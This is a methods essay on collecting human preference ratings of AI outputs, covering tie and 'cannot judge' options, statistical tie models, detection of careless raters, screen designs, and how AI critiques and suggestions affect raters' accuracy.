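Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "don't know" or "no opinion" option. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) reports nine experiments in three household surveys that compared questions with and without the option. People were more likely to choose it if they had less education, put little effort into answering, or answered in secret instead of aloud, and if the question came late in the survey. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to a change in the question. The researchers concluded that offering the option may not improve the data and may keep a survey from recording some real opinions.

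Raters resemble the people in those surveys who found the option most attractive, because raters usually work alone at a screen and make many of their judgments late in a long session.

Other researchers argue that forcing an answer creates an opinion where none existed. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points, and 18 of these involved greetings, thanks or similar small talk. They recommend adding an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often raters use it, and not penalizing them for it. They think frequent use may indicate ambiguous items or unclear criteria.

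The greeting is an imperfect argument for that option, because the rater could surely tell that the reply was fine and may just not have known what score to give it. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest the simpler remedy of asking whether such a response is acceptable or not.

Whether to offer the option depends on whether the people who would choose it could reach a judgment if they did the work. A common rule of thumb in surveys is to leave out "don't know" when respondents are familiar with the topic and include it when they are not. A programmer who hasn't yet traced the leap-year function could reach a verdict in a few minutes, and a "cannot judge" button lets them skip that work. A historian who has never written code can't judge the function, so a forced answer will be a guess. Screening raters for expertise therefore makes it safer to leave the option out.

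The 2002 findings are also less reassuring for rating than for opinion polls, because Krosnick and colleagues judged quality partly by whether people gave consistent answers. A rater who can't read code and always prefers the response with headings will be perfectly consistent, even when that response contains the faulty function.

### How often raters use these options

In 2022, Beck and colleagues ran the best-known labeling experiment on "don't know," offering the option to half of their labelers. Eckman and colleagues report that fewer than 3% chose it and that the distribution of labels hardly changed. They also describe a study in which labelers could mark their judgments about relations between things named in a text as "uncertain." Labelers did this more often for some genres, and a model trained to do the task performed poorly on the same genres. Eckman and colleagues take both results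 as preliminary evidence that the option provides useful information without encouraging satisficing.

The first result may not apply to long outputs, because each labeler in the experiment judged 20 tweets for hateful or offensive language (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*). Reading a tweet takes a few seconds, so choosing "don't know" saves almost no work, whereas choosing it for a pair of 1,000-word responses could save eight minutes.

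Tie rates also depend on how the client asks for the comparison. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers judge replies to people with concerns about vaccines. Some workers compared two replies directly and could choose "equal." Others scored single replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a tie when two replies received the same score.

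| | Direct comparison | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 8.5% | 19.5% |
| Agreement between workers | 57.3% | 44.2% |

Each score was for a single reply, so no worker chose a tie, and the 19.5% is not evidence that workers avoided a decision. If workers picked among the five scores uniformly at random, two scores would match 20% of the time, so a coarse scale can produce this many ties without any satisficing. A coarse scale also hides small differences that raters noticed, which is one reason to ask for a direct comparison when the ranking matters.

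### How statistical models interpret a tie

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't assign a probability to ties. Analysts often count a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena's developers did in their early rankings. Two older extensions do give ties a probability, and Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) apply both in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. Let a = e^r(A) and b = e^r(B) be the strengths of responses A and B.

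Davidson's model, from 1970, uses a tie parameter ν, which is greater than 0:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(B wins) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, uses a parameter κ, which is at least 1:

P(A wins) = a / (a + κb)

P(B wins) = b / (κa + b)

P(tie) = (κ² − 1)ab / [(a + κb)(κa + b)]

Rao and Kupper modeled a judge who declares a tie whenever the difference is too small to perceive, meaning below a threshold of log κ. Davidson instead required the odds of A beating B to stay at a to b, the ratio of their strengths, however many ties there are. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that Rao and Kupper's model doesn't meet this requirement. In both models, ties become more likely as the two strengths get closer.

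Suppose A has strength a = 2, B has strength b = 1, and ν is 0.5. Then ν√(ab) is 0.71 and the denominator is 3.71, so Davidson's model gives a tie probability of about 0.19. Now suppose 15% of raters click "tie" without reading and the rest follow the model. The observed tie rate is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.19, or about 0.31.

| | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads | 54% | 27% | 19% |
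| 15% tie without reading | 46% | 23% | 31% |

The difference in strength between the responses has not changed, but most ways of analyzing the votes now give a smaller estimate of it. The next table shows the estimated ratio of A's strength to B's.

| Method | Everyone reads | 15% tie without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, with ν held at 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| Davidson, with ν estimated from this pair | 2.00 | 2.00 |
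| Rao-Kupper, with κ estimated from this pair | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| Bradley-Terry, counting a tie as half a win | 1.74 | 1.59 |

The figures come from Davidson's model, so the other two methods differ from 2.00 even when every annotator reads the responses. Careless ties cause the drop across each row. Davidson's model avoids this drop only when its tie parameter, ν, is free to rise, here to 0.96, because the wins still split two to one. A ranking of many models normally uses one tie parameter for all pairs. If careless ties are concentrated on long responses, that parameter will be too low for those responses, and models that write at length will seem closer to their rivals than they are.

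A single tie parameter also fits real votes badly. On data from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), Ameli and colleagues found that both statistical models missed the observed tie rates by more than 10%. Giving each language model its own tie parameters reduced the error by two orders of magnitude. But the better fit doesn't explain why people chose ties. A language model could receive a high tie parameter because its long responses discourage reading.

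Annotators may not choose ties mainly because the two models are similarly good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three collections of Arena votes in which 30% to 40% were draws. Draws were about as common between models with similar ratings as between models with different ratings, though slightly rarer in the most unequal tenth of pairs. Among 3,000 prompts that GPT-4.1 rated for difficulty and subjectivity, draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest and 35% more likely on the most objective. A tie on a question both models can easily answer, such as the capital of France, is weak evidence about which is better overall.

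This conflicts with the tie models less than it seems to. With ν at 0.5, Davidson's model predicts 20% ties when the two sides are equally strong and 17% when one is four times as strong as the other. The share of draws in Tang's data also suggests that the data combined "tie" with "both are bad." Together, these two options made up 36% of all votes in the period that Chen and colleagues studied. If so, hard prompts on which both models failed may have obscured part of the link between easy prompts and true ties.

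### Recognizing ties that come from satisficing

The votes on one pair of outputs aren't enough to estimate how many ties are careless. The percentages of wins, losses and ties add up to 100, so only two are independent, but there are three unknowns: the ratio of the outputs' strengths, the tie parameter and the share of raters who chose a tie without reading. The client needs information from outside the votes, such as the text's length, the rater's identity or a record of their reading.

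Length is the easiest to vary. The client can reuse the planted-error design, pairing a correct response with a faulty one at 300 and at 1,200 words. The difference in quality is then the same at both lengths, so the rate of sincere "equally good" answers should be too, if raters notice the error equally well in both. Detecting a rise in ties from 19% to 31% takes about 200 independent judgments at each length, according to the formula in the section on planted errors.

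A rise in ties may mean that raters stopped reading, but a rater who reads everything can also miss the bug and sincerely but wrongly click "tie". Showing some raters only the faulty passage, as in a test of error detection, would help to separate the two causes.

A few raters may also account for many of the ties. If 20 raters judge random selections of pairs, and three of them always tie while the other 17 tie 19% of the time, the overall rate is 31%, the same as in the example above. The three are easy to spot, because chance alone would put nearly all raters with a true rate of 19% between 11% and 27% over 100 pairs. But if every rater ties without reading on 15% of pairs and ties on 19% of the rest, the overall rate is again 31% and no one stands out, so a client can't fix the problem by removing unusual raters.

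A high personal tie rate can also come from a different understanding of the question. In the multilingual comparisons collected by Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators declared a tie on naturalness in 2.5% of Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of French ones. For truthfulness, ties ranged from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish. Annotators also rejected 245 of the 2,450 planned comparisons, 211 of them in French or Spanish. The languages shared the same 20 instructions, so part of the difference may lie in the responses, but probably not all of it does. Haste is an unlikely explanation, given how long the annotators spent on each comparison. More probably, the teams had different ideas of how large a difference had to be to count.

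To test whether a rater who often chooses "tie" is careless or just has a high threshold for preferring one output, a client can include a few pairs with an obvious winner, such as an answer to the question paired with an answer to a different question. A careful rater with a high threshold will pick the winner, so a rater who also chooses "tie" on these pairs is probably not reading.

Reading records provide the most direct evidence of whether ties are sincere. A rater can reject a response after one fatal error, but can hardly establish that two long responses are equally good without reading both to the end, so sincere ties should involve at least as much reading as choices do. If raters spend 90 seconds on the pairs they tie and four minutes on the pairs they decide, they are probably using many of those ties to avoid the work of comparing. "Both are bad" and "cannot judge" are exceptions.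 A rater can dismiss two responses in the wrong language in a moment, and an honest rater without the right expertise should choose "cannot judge" early.

### What happens without the button

Removing the tie option after finding many careless ties doesn't remove the raters who weren't reading. In the example, suppose the raters who read both responses and found them equal now split evenly between A and B. If everyone reads, A wins 63% of the time. In the other cases, the result depends on what the 15% who don't read do instead of choosing a tie.

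| What non-readers do | Share choosing A, the stronger response |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | 61% |
| Choose the longer response, when that is A | 69% |
| Choose the longer response, when that is B | 54% |

If the tie button is removed and annotators guess at random instead, the result is the same as keeping the button and counting each tie as half a win, except that the client can no longer see the problem. Relying on a surface cue such as length is worse, because it biases the results toward the longer response rather than toward equality. Over thousands of pairs, this will favor models that write at length.

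Removing the option improves the labels only if some of these raters start to read. The experiments by Krosnick and colleagues suggest that some people can answer when a survey doesn't offer a "no opinion" option, but those surveys didn't require them to read a thousand words first. None of the rating studies above randomly removed the tie option for people judging long responses. A client can run that comparison cheaply and plant an error in half the pairs to check whether the forced choices are correct.

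A less drastic change is to make a tie take as much work as a choice. If the form requires a sentence explaining a preference for A, it should also require one for a tie, perhaps naming a passage from the end of each response. "Cannot judge" should require a reason from a short list, such as unfamiliar subject, unclear prompt or too little time. It should also pay the same, since raters who lose money by admitting ignorance will guess. To keep raters from using it as an easy way to get paid, the client can ask about their expertise before showing the responses and give different work to those who lack it.

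### Choosing by purpose

For ranking models, the client should offer "tie" and "both are bad" as separate answers and exclude "cannot judge" answers from the calculation. Computing the ranking both with and without ties is also useful. Tang and colleagues found that rating systems predicted later votes slightly better when they ignored ties, with average relative gains of 0.5% to 3.0% across four systems. Randomly discarding the same number of votes produced no gain. If removing ties makes two models change places, their order depends on what the ties mean, so the client should check how much annotators read before choosing a tie. Anyone tracking "both are bad" over time should also keep showing annotators a fixed set of old pairs. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged pairs to correct for rising standards, the average monthly increase for each model fell from 1.40 points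 to 0.19.

For training a reward model, a tie option is useful mainly because it keeps arbitrary choices out of the data. Raters forced to choose between two equally good responses may pick by length. The simplest way to handle tied pairs is to drop them, but the client could also train on them with one of the tie models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from doing so. In training, every tie pulls the two scores together, including a tie from someone who never reached the faulty code, so the client should use only ties with a credible record of reading. In the example with strengths of 2 and 1, one careless tie pulls the scores together about a fifth as hard as one careless vote for B. "Both are bad" needs separate treatment here too, because training on it as an ordinary tie would teach the reward model that the two answers are equal without teaching it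 that either is wrong.

To find ambiguous items, the client should offer all four answers (either response, "no preference" and "cannot judge") and count them by item instead of by rater. If three of five raters who read a pair to the end choose "no preference" or "cannot judge," the prompt or the criteria probably need revising. If one rater gives those answers on every pair, the problem is more likely that rater's effort, expertise or understanding of the task. Forced choices are least useful for this purpose because a three-to-two split looks the same whether the raters have opposing views or no view.

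## Designing the screen so that there is less to read

Changing the answer options doesn't reduce the amount of text raters have to read. A client can also change what raters read and how they read it, by splitting outputs into pieces, pointing raters to certain parts, adding help from a second model, or making it harder to skip ahead. Most of these designs save less time than they seem to, and each makes some errors harder to see.

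### Judging one passage or claim at a time

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 had people judge the long summaries, and most of those asked for one verdict on the whole text. The study then compared two ways of rating how faithful a summary is to its source, using 120 summaries, typically a little over 200 words long, of stories and biomedical papers. In one, raters gave the whole summary a single score. In the other, they marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the score was the share of supported clauses. Three people judged each summary each way. The table shows how much their scores for the same summary varied, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

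| Summaries | One score for the whole | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of the improvement comes from averaging. If a summary has 20 clauses and a rater misjudges a random 10% of them, the mistakes largely cancel out and the score varies by only about 7 points. Raters who give one overall score must also each decide what a 70 means. Closer agreement therefore doesn't show that raters found more errors. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order, but the clause scores had narrower margins of error and showed where the faults were.

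Judging a response in pieces usually takes longer than judging it whole. In a related test on story summaries, raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause and spent most of that time checking, since they could read a ten-word clause in under three seconds. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had raters use web searches to check single sentences from Google's Gemini, and collected about 25 ratings an hour. At that pace, a 900-word response with 45 sentences, which takes less than four minutes to read, would take 107 minutes to check and cost $27 at $15 an hour.

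The client saves time only if raters judge some of the pieces instead of all of them. When Krishna and colleagues kept a random half of the clause judgments, the ranking of summaries still resembled the full ranking (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match), but the variation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. This was a simulation, and the raters had judged every clause, so they knew the whole summary. The full score also included the judgments in the half-score, which raises the correlation. Judging half the clauses would save less than half the time, because the first five clauses of a summary took a median of 116 seconds each, while raters were still getting to know the source.

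Krishna and colleagues warn that sampling may miss problems in summaries with few errors. Suppose a response has 12 passages of 75 words, and three raters each judge a separate random selection of them. The middle columns show the chance that raters are given the one passage that contains an error. The last column shows the chance for a contradiction between two passages.

| Passages per rater | One given rater sees the error | At least one of three sees it | At least two of three see it | One given rater sees both sides of a contradiction |
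|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 58% | 16% | 5% |
| 6 | 50% | 88% | 50% | 23% |
| 9 | 75% | 98% | 84% | 55% |

These are upper limits on detection, since a rater can see an error without recognizing it. The client should draw a new sample for each rater, because if all three got the same six passages, the chance that anyone saw the error would stay at 50%. A majority vote would lose much of that benefit because often only one rater sees the error, so a single report should trigger a second look.

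Sampling works better for measuring a model than for labeling its responses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses contain one faulty passage, and each response goes to one rater, who judges half of it. Raters will see about ten of the faulty passages. The client can double that count to estimate the total, but the other ten or so faulty responses will still enter the dataset as clean.

When different people judge different passages of a response, they miss contradictions between those passages, even if every passage is judged. In the leap-year response, a rater has to read the explanation and the function together to see that they conflict. No single passage shows what the response omits, and nobody can judge its overall coherence from fragments. Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness and caution that their findings may not apply to coherence.

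Before adopting the design, a client can test it by preparing three faulty versions of each test response: one with a false sentence, one with a contradiction between distant passages and one with a missing requirement. Some raters then judge the responses in pieces, and others judge the full text. If the raters who see pieces find only the false sentences, they need a separate question about the whole response. Published studies are an uncertain guide to how large the pieces should be. *LongEval* called for better reporting in 2023, but *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, which includes a full reading of 284 papers from 2023 to 2025, found that many still left out what they had measured and who had judged it.

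### Highlighting the parts that matter

Highlighting leaves the whole text on the screen but suggests where to look. Krishna and colleagues tested it on source documents of about 5,000 words. They altered 50 clauses in story summaries, left another 50 unchanged, and asked raters which ones the story supported.

| Highlights in the source | Accuracy | Median time per clause | Median time for the first five clauses |
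|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Even the researchers' own highlights saved almost no time overall, although they nearly halved the time for the first five clauses. Raters who judge one response and move on are always at that early stage, so they might benefit more. Several raters said highlights were least useful when a summary was wrong. Software can highlight a sentence that supports a claim, but if no such sentence exists, the rater has to search the whole document to be sure.

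For pairwise preferences, a client could highlight the differences between the two responses, as programmers do when comparing versions of a file. No published study seems to have tested whether this helps raters. It reduces reading only when the responses share a lot of text. If two 400-word responses have 350 words in common, the rater can concentrate on 50 words in each, but responses written independently will differ almost everywhere. Highlighting differences also makes shared faults easier to miss. If both leap-year functions fail for 1900 in the same way, the faulty line won't be highlighted. A rater who misses it may still choose the better response, but will score both too high for correctness.

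On a large project, a model will choose which checkable claims to mark. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), language models marked errors in machine translations and in short reports written from data, and propaganda techniques in news articles. They agreed only moderately with people about which words to mark. On the reports, some models agreed with people as much as crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test agreed with each other, so a person choosing the claims might not do much better. Whether a person or a model chooses, raters may assume that unmarked text needs no checking.

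A test of any highlighting should therefore include planted errors outside the highlights. If raters find more of the highlighted errors but miss more of the others, the highlighting has only moved their attention. A second group of raters should judge the same responses in plain text, so that the client knows how many errors raters find unaided.

### Laying out a reasoning trace

Reasoning traces are obvious candidates for a better layout. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users of reasoning models tried to find and explain the errors in an example trace. Several found it too long and wanted a summary. Four couldn't connect the conclusions to their premises, and one complained of abrupt jumps between steps. They also looked for errors in different places. One started from the model's plan, another from its key assumptions, and a third from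 passages where the model repeated itself.

The researchers then built a tool called ReasonDiag. It splits a trace into sentences, labels each by its role (such as planning, calculating or checking), and uses a language model to work out which earlier steps each one relies on. It checks facts by searching the web, and checks logic by translating steps into formal statements and using a program called Z3 to test whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The screen shows the steps along a line, with red arcs from each suspected error to the later steps that depend on it. An outline with short summaries appears below, along with the original text.

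In a test on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught about 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. In a trace with 90 checkable steps, five of them wrong, ReasonDiag at its test rates would flag 13 steps, including four real errors. A rater who checked only the flagged steps, at a minute each, would finish in 13 minutes instead of 90 but miss the fifth error.

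Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two traces. They gave it an average of 6.3 out of 7 for locating errors and 5.4 for showing clearly how errors spread. When many steps were linked, one participant said, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which." No comparison group read the plain text, so these ratings don't show that the tool helped people find more errors or work faster. The participants were mostly students, and they judged the two traces in an interview, which is different from working as a rater with a hundred traces to finish.

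The layout revealed one kind of gap that sampling can't. One question in the study was about the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977. A participant noticed a branch of the diagram that ended early, and found that the model had collected facts about the player Roy White and then dropped him without making the comparison. But a step that the model never began would leave no branch. A client should compare the tool with plain text on traces that include missing steps and errors the software failed to flag.

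### Summaries and critiques written by another model

A machine-written summary saves the most reading but is the riskiest aid, because the rater ends up judging the summary instead of the response. A summary of the leap-year response might say "explains the rule and gives a working function." It could also correct a contradiction or leave out a faulty detail. Before paying any raters, the client can plant errors in 50 responses, have the model summarize them, and count how many errors still appear in the summaries. If half are missing, raters who read only the summaries can find at most half.

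Written critiques point back to the original text, so a rater can check them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on faults in code. OpenAI's contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed it, some starting from the model's comments. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

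In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than unaided reviewers did. Reviewers who used it wrote more complete critiques than unaided reviewers and raised fewer false problems than CriticGPT alone. They outperformed unaided reviewers 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, which suggests that they spent more effort checking its comments than looking for problems it had missed.

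McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless." When it reported a problem, a second rater saw the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The fourfold difference overstates how much critiques help raters notice faults, because CriticGPT had already selected the responses that seemed faulty. To measure the effect of the critiques alone, raters would have to judge the same selected responses with and without them.

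The code in the study was usually short, and the researchers did not investigate bugs spread across many lines. They also kept only the largest block of code in each response, so the results don't show whether a critic would notice a mismatch between an explanation and a function.

CriticGPT's successor reviews much larger programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an OpenAI reviewer that can read a whole code repository and run the code. They write that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical deployment. They chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. In their formula, a comment is worth showing if

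P(correct) × value of the catch − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Suppose a rater takes a minute to check a flag, which costs 25 cents, and each false alarm does another 10 cents of damage. If 31% of flags are correct, as with ReasonDiag, flagging is worthwhile only if each correct flag is worth more than $1.03. At 80%, that threshold falls to about 34 cents.

Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This measures acceptance, not accuracy, since a comment can persuade a developer to change correct code. The same underlying model also writes code for OpenAI's developers, so it may miss the same errors when writing and reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee.

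### What raters do with wrong suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people reject wrong suggestions. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers tables from company reports, each with a carbon emissions figure "according to the AI," and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which figures counted, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

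People with a favorable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, although it was only 75 pence and may have seemed out of reach. The experiment shows that a person checking a suggestion can easily miss an error when finding it requires applying a rule instead of comparing two numbers. Every worker saw a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how many errors they would have caught without one.

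Suggestions also pull raters toward the model's opinion. In *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024), five people scored 100 lines of dialogue, then saw the problems GPT-4 had listed and could change their scores. They never saw GPT-4's own scores, but the correlation between their scores and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82. Agreement between the raters rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Most changes were downward, and all of them came where GPT-4 had listed a problem. Some of the problems were surely real, since annotators in a separate check judged 86% of GPT-4's verdicts correct. But advice that everyone sees will increase agreement whether it is right or wrong, so the higher agreement isn't evidence that the advice helped.

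Jain and colleagues varied how much of their AI fact-checker's output raters saw, using 280 sentences on which it had low confidence. When the AI's verdict was correct, raters who saw only the search results and quotations it had found were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, they did about as well as unaided raters (64% against 62%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84% or more when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

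In a later round, raters from the same pool had become better at checking facts, and showing them only the quoted evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. A client who tests an assistant on new raters should therefore test it again after a few weeks.

The largest recent comparison found the same trade-off. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. One form of help showed raters up to three candidate answers with short reasons. In another, the AI split the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about. The table shows the accuracy of the majority answer from three raters on items that the model got wrong when working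 alone.

| Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Change on items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Claude Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

If the model is right on a share p of items, and help raises accuracy by g points on those and lowers it by l points on the rest, then

overall change = p × g − (1 − p) × l

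Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items. Its help raised raters' accuracy by 7.3 points on those items and lowered it by 16.1 points on the rest, so overall accuracy changed by 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or −0.8 points. To break even, the model would have had to be right 69% of the time. Although overall accuracy changed little, raters with help corrected the model on only about 7% of all items, compared with 12.7% for unaided raters. A client who hires people to catch a model's mistakes would therefore lose nearly half of those corrections.

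Shi and colleagues did not identify the causal effect of the AI's help, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Still, their findings are consistent with over-reliance on the AI. In one dataset, the AI filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. In another, the model's first choice was sometimes wrong while the right answer was also on the list. In those cases, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, even though the list was in random order.

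There is also little sign that advice saves time. Jain and colleagues collected about 14 ratings an hour across their assisted and unassisted groups, compared with 25 in the earlier unassisted round. The sentences in the later round were harder, so the assistance may not have caused the slowdown.

To test machine help, a client should assign raters at random to work with or without it and report the results separately for items the model got right and wrong. The test set should include faults the model missed and correct text that it wrongly flagged. The client can also collect the rater's own verdict before showing the critique, and keep both answers. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making an initial decision reduced over-reliance. The rater still has to read everything, but the client learns which judgments the critique changed.

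### Making raters reach the end

Designs that enforce reading don't save time. A rater who would have spent two minutes on 900 words needs nearly four to read them all, and the client has to pay for the extra time.

PreferRead blurs the text except for a small window that shows a few words at a time. De Langis and colleagues used it to record reading and had no comparison group that saw ordinary text, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Some comments in their pilot were favorable, including that the window helped people focus. But the window makes it harder to compare a sentence with one three paragraphs earlier, so it may hide contradictions. Revealing one paragraph at a time and leaving earlier ones visible would avoid this problem. The button that reveals the next paragraph could stay inactive for 11 seconds after a 75-word paragraph appears, which is how long the paragraph takes to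 read at 400 words a minute, though a rater could look elsewhere while waiting.

De Langis and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, comprehension questions about the later part of each response. A question takes perhaps 15 seconds to answer and gives raters a reason to scroll down. But raters may search for the answer and skip the text around it. A question such as "Which years does the function get wrong?" would also give away the planted error. The client should ask about a neutral detail and measure whether raters find more errors in passages that the question doesn't mention.

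Prompts to slow down have worked in surveys, but slower raters may not read more. The nearest test on model outputs is the office-work experiment described earlier, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, whose participants were not paid raters. They judged most accurately whether the work contained errors when they were asked "what if" questions about the AI's plan. They judged least accurately when asked about the plan's assumptions, and using both kinds of question was also worse than using no prompt. Because a thoughtful-sounding prompt can make judgments less accurate, a test needs a group that sees no prompt. It also needs some responses without errors, to show whether the prompt only makes raters more suspicious.

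### One comparison on two screens

In an invented example, a user asks for seven nut-free dinners for under $60. The prompt has 100 words and each response has 400. Response A begins with a statement that every dish is nut-free, but Saturday's noodles, near the end, use satay sauce, which usually contains peanuts. Response B is safe but stops after six dinners. B is better because A could hurt someone.

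The first screen shows each response in full. On the second, a model picks four 50-word passages from each response and groups them under the user's three requirements, with the full text one click away. The times are based on 240 words a minute for reading, ten seconds for each mark and 30 seconds for a short explanation. Pay is again 25 cents a minute.

| | Full text | Grouped by requirement |
|---|---|---|
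| What the rater sees | The prompt, then A and B side by side | The prompt, then "Seven dinners," "No nuts" and "Under $60," with passages from A and B under each |
| Words on the screen | 900 | 500 |
| What the rater does | Chooses a response and explains why | Marks each requirement as met or unmet for A and B, then chooses and explains why |
| Time | 4 minutes 15 seconds | 3 minutes 35 seconds |
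| Cost | $1.06 | $0.90 |
| B's missing dinner | Visible to a rater who counts | Easy to see under "Seven dinners" |
| A's satay sauce | Visible to a rater who reaches Saturday | Visible only if the model picks that passage |

The second screen has 44% less text but saves only 16% of the time, because the extra marks take a minute. It also makes B's omission much easier to notice. But if the model searches for the word "nut," it will show A's opening promise and leave out the noodles. Every rater who trusts the screen will then think A meets all three requirements and B doesn't, and choose A.

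Raters can make the same mistake with the full text, but they won't all stop reading at the same place. If each has a 60% chance of reaching Saturday and recognizing the satay sauce, at least one of three will find it 94% of the time. On the second screen, a bad selection can mislead all three, and their unanimous vote will look like strong evidence for A. Before switching, the client should have a person check the selected passages for a sample of pairs with known faults and count how often the fault is missing from the screen.

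## Screening collected ratings for careless raters

Some raters will submit careless judgments however good the screen is, so a client also has to check the ratings for carelessness. Psychologists do this by calculating indices from each respondent's finished answers, separately from attention checks and response-time cutoffs. The R package *careless* (2023) computes the main indices, which suit questionnaires where everyone answers the same long list of questions. Preference data are structured quite differently, so a client can borrow the reasoning behind each index but usually not the formula.

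### Four indices from survey research

Longstring is the length of the longest run of identical answers. Someone who answers 3, 4, 4, 4, 2 has a longstring of 3. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, advise computing longstring for each page and then taking the maximum or the average across pages. They restrict the index to consecutive questions about at least two different things, since a careful respondent may give the same answer to ten questions about job satisfaction.

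Mahalanobis distance measures how far a person's answers lie from the average, allowing for which answers usually go together:

D² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

Here x is the person's list of answers, x̄ is the list of average answers, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how the answers vary together. Suppose answers to "I like parties" and "I enjoy crowds" have a correlation of 0.8. A person one standard deviation above average on both has a D² of 1.1, while a person one above on parties and one below on crowds has a D² of 10, although neither answer is unusual alone.

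Even-odd consistency needs several scales, which are sets of questions that each measure one trait. For each scale, the researcher averages a person's answers to the even-numbered and odd-numbered questions separately, then calculates the correlation r between the two averages across scales. The usual correction for using half-length scales is 2r / (1 + r), so an r of 0.6 becomes 0.75.

Synonym and antonym indices compare a person's answers to matched questions. *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* (Curran, 2016) describes matching questions by meaning, such as "happy" with "sad," or by how strongly their answers correlate across the sample. Researchers then calculate each person's correlation across the pairs, which should be high for synonyms and strongly negative for antonyms.

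| Index | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Longstring | The same answer all the way down | Random clicks, and patterns such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Random clicks that produce odd combinations | A person who always gives the average answer |
| Even-odd consistency | Random clicks | Straightlining, which leaves little or no variation to correlate |
| Synonyms and antonyms | Random clicks, and agreement with both "happy" and "sad" | A chatbot, or anyone else who is consistent without effort |

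Some careful people look careless on these measures. An honest person with an unusual combination of traits has a high Mahalanobis distance, for instance.

### Why researchers use several indices

*Identifying Careless Responses in Survey Data* (Meade and Craig, 2012) classified 10% to 12% of undergraduates who took a long survey as careless. Some answered in random patterns and others in non-random ones, and no single index caught both. Citing this work, Curran notes that the indices can correlate positively, negatively or not at all. A person whom one index flags may be less likely to trigger another, because someone who gives the same answer throughout cannot also be clicking at random.

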